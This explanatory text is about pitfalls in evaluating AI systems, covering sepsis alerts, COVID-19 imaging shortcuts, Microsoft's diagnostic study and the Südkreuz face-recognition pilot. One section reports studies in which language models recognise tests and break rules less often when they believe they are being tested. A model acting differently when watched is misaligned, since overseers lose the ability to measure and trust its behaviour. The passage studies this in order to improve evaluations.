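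A high ROC-AUC for whole visits does not mean that each alert is useful. When the researchers judged every score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

Testing a model in live use can also distort the outcome. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. During the study, the new version triggered alerts while the original ran silently, so this bias would favour the new version. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests the bias was small. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

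### COVID-19 scans and shortcuts

External validation can also reveal that a model never learned to recognise the disease it was built to detect. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They concluded that none was fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

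Many developers had combined images from several public collections. Some took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of young children with and without pneumonia. A model could then do well by telling adults from children. This is called shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with the disease.

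DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The models scored very well on held-out images from the same sources as the training data and much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers traced the predictions partly to features outside the lungs, such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders.

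Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, showed that a classifier could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. If pneumonia is far more common at one hospital than another, a classifier can raise its score just by recognising the hospital.

As with the COVID-19 cough recordings, a random split cannot expose this kind of fault. Data from a new hospital can, but only if the sick and healthy patients there come from the same source. If an evaluator takes COVID-19 images from one new hospital and healthy images from another, the test may have the same fault. Evaluators can also run a quick extra check by blanking out the lungs in the images. A model that still separates sick patients from healthy ones is probably using something other than the disease.

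### Microsoft's diagnostic study

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to imitate a panel of doctors. The system questions a simulated patient record, orders tests and then makes a final diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
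|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The system led by 47 points on the very hard cases and 33 on the typical ones, so the size of its lead depended on the case mix.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study and how Microsoft built the hard set. The set contains 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, so the researchers did not pick cases that suited the system. But the journal chose those cases for their difficulty and teaching value. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

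The physicians in the 2025 version were 21 generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, and they averaged 20%. They could not use search engines or other references, because the published cases and their answers are online. This protected the test from cheating but took away tools that doctors use every day. In the 2026 version, access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, which suggests how much the restriction matters. Even with references, the study compared the system with individual doctors. In practice a generalist would refer many of these patients to specialists, and neither version tested a specialist team.

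The simulation also makes some parts of medicine easier than they are. In the 2025 version, a language model with access to the full case file, including the diagnosis, answered every question in clear clinical language. If someone ordered a test the real patient never had, the model invented a plausible result. Nori and colleagues adopted this rule because participants could infer from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the answers questioned only eight and found that none gave away the diagnosis. It is harder to rule out that the invented results slightly favoured the correct diagnosis.

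Real patients forget things and describe symptoms vaguely. Tests can be painful, risky, slow or unavailable, but the simulation counted only their estimated price. The simulation also did not include treatment after a correct diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether patients would have fared better.

Test cases may also have been in a model's training data. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the tested models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the rest. This is good evidence against memorisation by the 2025 models. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best results in the new study came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Training data for newer models may include cases that were too recent for the earlier ones, so the 2025 check does not automatically apply to the newer models.

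According to the same report, the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED. This public database holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where Microsoft also plans to have patients talk to MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with those of physicians. That study would add real patients and a later period, which the simulation lacked, but not a new hospital. Showing a benefit to patients would take a randomised trial such as MASAI.

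### Language models that recognise a test

An X-ray classifier gives the same output for an image whether or not the image is part of a test, but a language model's output can depend on signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a request no real user would make. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

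Whether a model recognises a test matters if recognition changes its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied hidden rule-breaking and altered how strongly a model's written reasoning treated the situation as a test. The model broke rules less often when it took the situation for a test and more often when it did not.

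Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5% of real tasks. It recognises 60% of test tasks as tests and never breaks the rule in those. If it breaks the rule at its usual rate in the other 40%, the measured rate is 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. Repeating the test at ten more companies would not correct this underestimate, because the bias comes from the difference between test tasks and real ones.

One remedy is to build the test from real requests, with users' permission, and to check that neither people nor a classifier can tell the test from real use. This is fairly easy for the city's benefits assistant, since the evaluator can replay questions from the log. It is harder for an agent that sends emails or changes files, because a safe test needs imitation email and file systems, which may reveal that it is a test. Evaluators can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested,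 but a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

The problem of models behaving differently in tests than in real use is most serious for tests of safety and honesty, where a model may have learned that it is expected to behave well when tested. It usually matters less for ordinary factual questions, because the best answer is the same in both settings. Experiments so far have shown the effect in some models and scenarios, but they have not established how large it is in a typical evaluation. The most direct way to measure it is to compare test results with a sample of real use after release.

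### Whether one external test can validate a model

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a successful test cannot show that a model is valid in general, because performance varies between populations and ways of measuring, and changes over time.

The Epic results support them. At each of the four health systems, the 95% interval for the new version's ROC-AUC extended only about 0.01 either side of the estimate. Anyone who saw a single site would think the matter settled. But the four estimates have a standard deviation of 0.046. If hospitals differ from one another roughly as a bell curve describes, a standard 95% prediction interval for a fifth hospital is

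0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.046 × √(1 + 1/4)

which runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. The multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96 because there are only four sites. Adding patients at the same four sites would hardly narrow this range, while adding sites would.

Large reviews have the same limitation. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* covered 84 studies and 235 models and found an average ROC-AUC of 0.79 among those with external validation. The review warns against treating this average as precise or general, because results differed so much between studies.

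One poor result in an external test is enough to refute a claim that a model works everywhere, as in the 2021 study of Epic's model. A good result is strong evidence that the model will work at the same hospital in the near future, and good results from several varied hospitals make success at the next one more likely. A hospital that resembles none of them should first run the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff.

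This advice is hard for small hospitals to follow. One that sees 2,000 patients a year would need more than five years to collect the 11,000 patients in the earlier calculation. *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* notes that most healthcare organisations lack the data systems they need to update a model for their own population. Small hospitals could pool their results with those of similar hospitals, but this would introduce some bias if the hospitals are less similar than they thought.

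Monitoring after release is limited by the same shortage of data. Suppose the accuracy of the city's assistant falls from 80% to 75%. Detecting the fall with 80% power takes about 1,090 graded answers from before it and as many from after, by the formula used earlier for separate groups. If the city grades 100 random answers a month, collecting the second set will take about 11 months. Signs that are easier to track can give an earlier warning, such as a jump in the number of alerts, a new type of question or a software update from the supplier, but they show only that something has changed, not whether accuracy has fallen.

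A medical model can also look worse because it succeeds. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the disease never develops, the records show a false alarm. Alerts that prompt a diagnosis have the opposite effect, and researchers cannot tell from the records alone which effect is larger. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that there is no standard solution. Their own sites could not switch the alerts off to test both versions silently, because staff already depended on them. Withholding alerts from a small random group of patients would separate the two effects, but doctors could reasonably refuse if they believe that the alerts save lives. A hospital is therefore most likely to get an undistorted measurement if it tests the model before doctors receive any alerts.

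## Appraising a finished evaluation: the example of live face recognition

Few people who rely on an evaluation can rerun it. A minister, hospital manager or journalist usually has to make a decision using only the report and perhaps some criticism of it. They can still check the design by asking the questions that the evaluator should have asked at each stage.

### Nine questions and what the answers mean

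| Question | An answer that sinks the claim | An answer that only weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | The study measured a different system, task or outcome | The claim is broader than the result, but a narrower one would fit |
| Where did the cases come from? | Selection made success easier, by an unknown and possibly large amount | The cases were convenient but similar to real ones in what affects success |
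| Was the test independent of development? | Developers tuned or chose the system on the test cases | An interested party ran the test, but on fresh cases |
| What was the comparison? | The claim is "better", but nothing was compared or one side had an advantage | The comparison was fair, but not with what people would otherwise use |
| Who graded the results? | Graders knew which system they were grading, and the grade was a matter of opinion | Graders knew, but the outcome was clear-cut |
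| Which results are missing? | The missing results could reverse the conclusion | The conclusion holds even if they all went badly |
| How uncertain is the result? | The interval includes values that would make the claim false | The interval is wide, but the claim holds throughout it |
| How did subgroups do? | The claim covers everyone, and one group fares badly | The report gives only an average, and claims no more |
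| Will it transfer? | The new setting differs in something known to affect performance | It differs in ways that nobody has tested |

An appraisal starts with the claim because the answers to the other questions depend on it. For example, a test on a company's own staff may support a claim about staff, but it can't support one about customers.

Reports often leave some of these questions unanswered. A reader can ask the evaluators and, until they reply, consider how much the worst plausible answer would weaken the findings. The reader should not add the answers up into a score, because eight good answers do not make up for testing the system on cases that were in its training data.

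### The pilot at Südkreuz station

From August 2017 to July 2018, Germany's Federal Police tested live face recognition at Berlin Südkreuz, a station that about 106,000 people pass through each day. Software from three suppliers compared faces in the station's video with a database of volunteers, who stood in for wanted people. Each volunteer carried a transponder that recorded when they walked through the test area, so the police knew whom the software should have recognised.

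The pilot had 312 volunteers in its first half and 201 in its second, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin-Südkreuz* (2018), a government answer to questions in the German parliament. The database held good photographs of the volunteers in the first half. In the second half, it held several images of each person from the station's surveillance video, to imitate the poorer photographs that police often have of suspects.

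The police published their report in October 2018 and judged two of the three systems suitable for practical use. According to DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019), the Interior Ministry said the system was 80% accurate and falsely identified only one person in 1,000. The minister said it could now be widely introduced.

### How the headline figures were computed

Apart from the police report, the most detailed public account of the figures is the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), in which opposition members quote the police results and the government answers their questions. The "overall system" that produced the best hit rates combined all three products.

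| Arrangement | Volunteers recognised | Other people wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| First half, three systems combined | 76.7% | 0.67% |
| First half, average for a single system | 68.5% | Not given |
| Second half, an alarm from any system counts | Over 80% | 0.34% |
| Second half, the systems must agree | About two thirds | 0.00018% |

Counting an alarm from any of the systems catches more of the wanted people but also includes every system's false alarms. In the second half, this arrangement reached the ministry's figure of 80%, but it wrongly matched one person in 294, not one in 1,000.

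The government's counts may explain the lower figure. On the days the police checked in the second half, the three systems together produced 6,760 false alarms among about 2.01 million people, or 0.34%, an average of 0.11% per system, which is close to one in 1,000. If the ministry used this average, it paired the hit rate of three systems with the false alarm rate of one. The headline claim would then fail at the first question, although the separate results for each arrangement could still be sound.

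Two other figures are hard to reconcile. *Imminent dystopia?* (Eireiner, 2020) cites the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, for hit rates of 12% to 65.8% for the individual systems in the first half. An average of 68.5% cannot be higher than every rate in it, so either the two sources are measuring different things or one is wrong. The government also counted 4,397 false alarms among about 930,000 people in the first half, which is 0.47%, not the reported 0.67%. Averaging daily rates instead of dividing the totals could produce the gap, but the government's answer does not explain it.

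The claim of success was also hard to test. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten und Echtzeitüberwachung von Verhalten* (2017) records that, when the pilot began, the government said success did not depend on any particular recognition rate. The government would consider the pilot successful if the police found a "significant added value" for their work. Without a threshold fixed in advance, almost any result could have met that standard.

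### How many alarms would be right

Even with a false alarm rate below 1%, most alarms can be wrong, because very few of the people who walk through a station are wanted. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras and ten of them are wanted. At the first-half rate of 0.67%, the software raises about 670 false alarms. If it also finds eight of the ten, only 8 of about 678 alarms are correct, or about 1.2%.

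| 100,000 passers-by, 10 wanted (invented numbers) | Wanted people found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, three systems combined | 8 | 670 | 1.2% |
| Second half, any system | 8 | 340 | 2.3% |
| Second half, systems must agree | 7 | 0.2 | About 97% |

Friedrich and colleagues convert the two higher rates into one in 150 and one in 294 passers-by "falsely classified as a violent offender". They present these as averages for face recognition systems, but the rates are for the three systems combined. The passers-by were wrongly matched with volunteers, because nobody in the database was a suspect.

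The last row of the table shows that face recognition can be useful even when the base rate is low. Requiring agreement lost some of the hits but removed almost all the false alarms. The false-alarm rate of 0.00018% is imprecise because it corresponds to only about four people among 2.01 million, but even if it were three times as high, more than 90% of alarms would be correct. It is less certain that the hit rate of two thirds would hold outside the pilot.

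The number of false alarms also depends on the size of the database. The police mentioned about 600 people at liberty whom they considered potential terrorists. If each photograph adds the same small chance of a false match, expanding the database from 312 people to 600 raises the false alarm rate from 0.67% to about 1.3%, or 1,300 false alarms per 100,000 passers-by. The police could set a stricter threshold to reduce the rate, but would then miss more of the people they were looking for.

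### The volunteers and the photographs

Any adult who used the station regularly could take part. Eireiner reports that participants received a 25-euro voucher and that those who walked through most often could win further prizes, such as an Apple Watch. The government called the volunteers a "mirror image" of the station's travellers but, when asked, gave no breakdown by age, sex or skin colour. The police had wanted at least 84 volunteers to make the selection representative, but recruiting more volunteers does not make a group representative.

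The volunteers also had reasons to cooperate. FIfF, a German association of computer scientists, wrote that an earlier police trial at Mainz station had failed largely because people did not look towards the cameras. Someone who has volunteered to be recognised may look up more often than other travellers, and certainly more often than a person avoiding the police. The government said it saw no reason to expect different results in real use, but it had not asked the volunteers about their behaviour or measured the effect of hats, scarves or looking down.

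This problem affects the hit rate much more than the false alarm rate. The false alarms came mostly from ordinary travellers, who had not volunteered and had no prize to win. They could avoid the marked test area, but were otherwise similar to the people the system was meant to scan. The false alarm figures are therefore more trustworthy than the 80% hit rate, at least for that station and a database of that size.

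The second half was supposed to show that the software could cope with poor photographs, but the hit rate was higher than with good ones. The database images came from the same station's cameras, so they probably shared angles and lighting with the video the software searched. The government replied that other stations had similar cameras, but a similar camera in another place would have a different view. The database also held several images of each person, which gave the software more chances to find a match.

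Other conditions changed too. Fewer volunteers took part, and the first-half analysis covered only October to January, according to the opposition members' questions. Comparing the two halves therefore cannot isolate the effect of photograph quality. A better test would have used images from another station and run both the good and the poor photographs on the same video.

The evaluation was better separated from the suppliers. They installed and maintained the software but did not receive the test data, and the systems ran on a closed network. But the police evaluated a tool that they hoped to use. Endstation's *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018), a statement by opponents of the project, objects that no independent scientists took part. This weakens confidence in the results but doesn't show that they are wrong.

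### What nobody compared or checked

The police's broadest claim was that face recognition could bring substantial added value to their work. The pilot could not measure this, because none of the volunteers was wanted and no alarm led to police action. To support the claim, the police would have needed to compare searches with and without the software, counting the wanted people found and the hours officers spent.

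The government also said that officers would check every alarm and quickly recognise the false ones. When asked for the results of this check, it replied that the check "was not part of the test". This omission matters because, at the first-half rates in the example above, an officer would see about 84 false alarms for each correct one. The government noted that people become less attentive to video after 20 minutes, so officers who see many false alarms in a row may start to dismiss real ones.

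The hit rate depends on how the police treated missing transponder records. If a volunteer forgot the transponder, the software could still recognise their face, but a failure to recognise them would not be recorded. Suppose volunteers make 100 walks with a transponder and 20 without, and the software recognises them on 75% of the walks in each group. The police would record 75 hits and 25 misses from the first group, but 15 hits and no misses from the second. Counting all of these gives 90 hits out of 115, or 78% instead of 75%.

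The government could not say how many correct matches involved people without transponders, because nobody had worked this out during the test and the police had since deleted the personal data. It is therefore unclear whether the hit rate has this bias. The answer also does not describe how graders decided whether an alarm was correct, or whether they knew what the transponder records showed.

The police usually checked at least seven days in each month instead of the whole year. That would be enough if they had chosen the days at random, but the government's answer does not give the method. In the second half they checked 6,835 of about 18,000 transponder records and counted 567 misses. If each record were one walk, the hit rate would be about 92%, well above the rates the opposition members quote. The police presumably counted walks in some other way, so a reader can't reproduce the hit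 rate from these counts.

### Uncertainty, subgroups and transfer

Thousands of recorded walks make the hit rate look very precise, but they came from a few hundred people. Some faces are easier to recognise than others, so repeated walks by the same person are not independent. In the extreme case, the software always recognises some volunteers and never recognises the rest. With 312 volunteers who walked equally often, the standard error of a 76.7% hit rate would be

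√(0.767 × 0.233 / 312) = 2.4 percentage points

The prizes encouraged some people to walk through more often than others, which could make the error larger still. For most decisions, though, a chance error of 5 points would matter less than not knowing how the hit rate would change among people who do not want to be recognised.

The missing subgroup results are more serious. When the government was asked about people with darker skin, it referred to its aim of recruiting volunteers who were representative of travellers and gave no error rates. An average false alarm rate of 0.34% could hide a much higher rate in one group, as earlier tests of face matching have found. To measure the rate in each group, the police would have had to record the apparent sex and skin colour of both the people wrongly matched and a random sample of everyone who passed. Recruiting more volunteers would not fix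 this, because the false alarms involve passers-by.

Südkreuz was also a modern, well-lit station. Endstation points out that the pilot did not test how well the software recognised uncooperative people, such as those who partly cover their faces. The hit rate at this station is therefore a poor guide to how well the software would work in a dim underpass, or on the people the police most want to find. In January 2020 the ministry announced that it would not introduce the technology immediately, which Eireiner suggests may have been a response to public criticism.

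### What a British test did better

The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test, described earlier, evaluated the software that British police use to search custody photographs. Unlike the police at Südkreuz, the laboratory was not a potential user of the system it tested. It also measured false positives separately by ethnicity and sex, and found rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.04% for white people overall. The Südkreuz answers contain no comparable breakdown, so the British results look less fair partly because the test was better designed to detect differences between groups.

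Its claim is narrower, however. Searching stored photographs for a known suspect differs from live recognition, in which people move, look away and pass through changing light. The base rate also differs. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women, half of whom are in the collection, and each search returns at most one match. If the software finds 99% of those who are there and wrongly matches 9.9% of the others, it returns 495 correct matches and about 50 false ones, so about 91% of the matches are right.

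Neither the error rate nor the share of correct matches is enough on its own. In the earlier Südkreuz example, with a false alarm rate of 0.67%, only about 1% of alarms were correct. In the British example most matches are right, but 50 women who are not in the collection could still be wrongly linked to someone who is. At a rate of 0.04%, that number would be less than one. A test of the software alone cannot measure how often officers would reject a wrong match.

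### Formal instruments for appraisal

Researchers have turned questions like these into published instruments, but the instruments have different purposes.

| Instrument | Purpose | Written for |
|---|---|---|
| PROBAST+AI | Judging the risk of bias, and whether results apply to the reader's question | Medical prediction models |
| TRIPOD+AI | Listing what a report should contain | Medical prediction models |
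| REFORMS | Guiding and reporting studies, with questions about leakage and generalisation | Scientific research that uses machine learning |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Planning, running and reporting automated benchmarks | Language models and AI agents |

A reader deciding whether to trust a medical model should use PROBAST+AI, because a study can report every item in TRIPOD+AI and still have a biased design. TRIPOD+AI is more useful to someone writing or editing the report. None of the four was written for live face recognition, but a reader using REFORMS would check the second-half photographs, because it covers links between the data used to build or set up a system and the data used to test it.

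NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST says that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation. Such benchmarks would not, for example, show whether officers notice false alarms.

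There is little direct evidence in AI research that such instruments improve studies. Kapoor and Narayanan's trial of their "model info sheet", described earlier, is weak evidence because they already knew which errors the sheet had to expose.

A convincing test of a checklist would randomly assign research teams to plan a study with or without it, then have blinded reviewers judge the designs. Counting completed checklist items would not be enough, because teams can report more without improving their designs. Comparing papers from before and after a journal adopts a checklist would also provide weak evidence, because research habits may have been changing anyway.

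Good reporting helps even when it does not improve the design. Because the authorities at Südkreuz had said where the second-half photographs came from, others could criticise the fault in them and see which conclusion to reject. A checklist is most likely to improve the design if evaluators use it before collecting data, when they can still find photographs from another station or keep the records that later readers will need.

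### What regulators could require

A regulator could have the power to demand missing evidence that outside readers can only ask for. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (July 2026) proposes such a power for high-risk systems. The society argues that existing records often do not show how a system would behave with other users or in other conditions, and that companies have little incentive to find out. For face recognition, a regulator could require a new test of false alarms by skin colour and sex if nobody had kept those figures.

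The society makes four other recommendations:

- The UK government should make one body responsible for finding uses of AI that no regulator covers.
- Regulators should expect evaluations to reflect real use, including differences between groups and changes over time.
- Regulators should build up their own statistical expertise, possibly by sharing specialists.
- Regulators should give organisations statistical guidance on evaluating the AI they use.

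The paper uses cases from health data, education and financial services, so applying it to policing extends its argument to a new field. Its proposals also depend on one another. For example, a regulator without statisticians could demand a subgroup analysis and then accept one that included too few people to detect a serious difference.

The proposed guidance includes a defined method for testing whether an updated or replacement model is as good as the old one before it goes live. For police face recognition, this would mean setting the largest acceptable increase in errors for any group, then running both algorithms on the same images at the settings officers will use.
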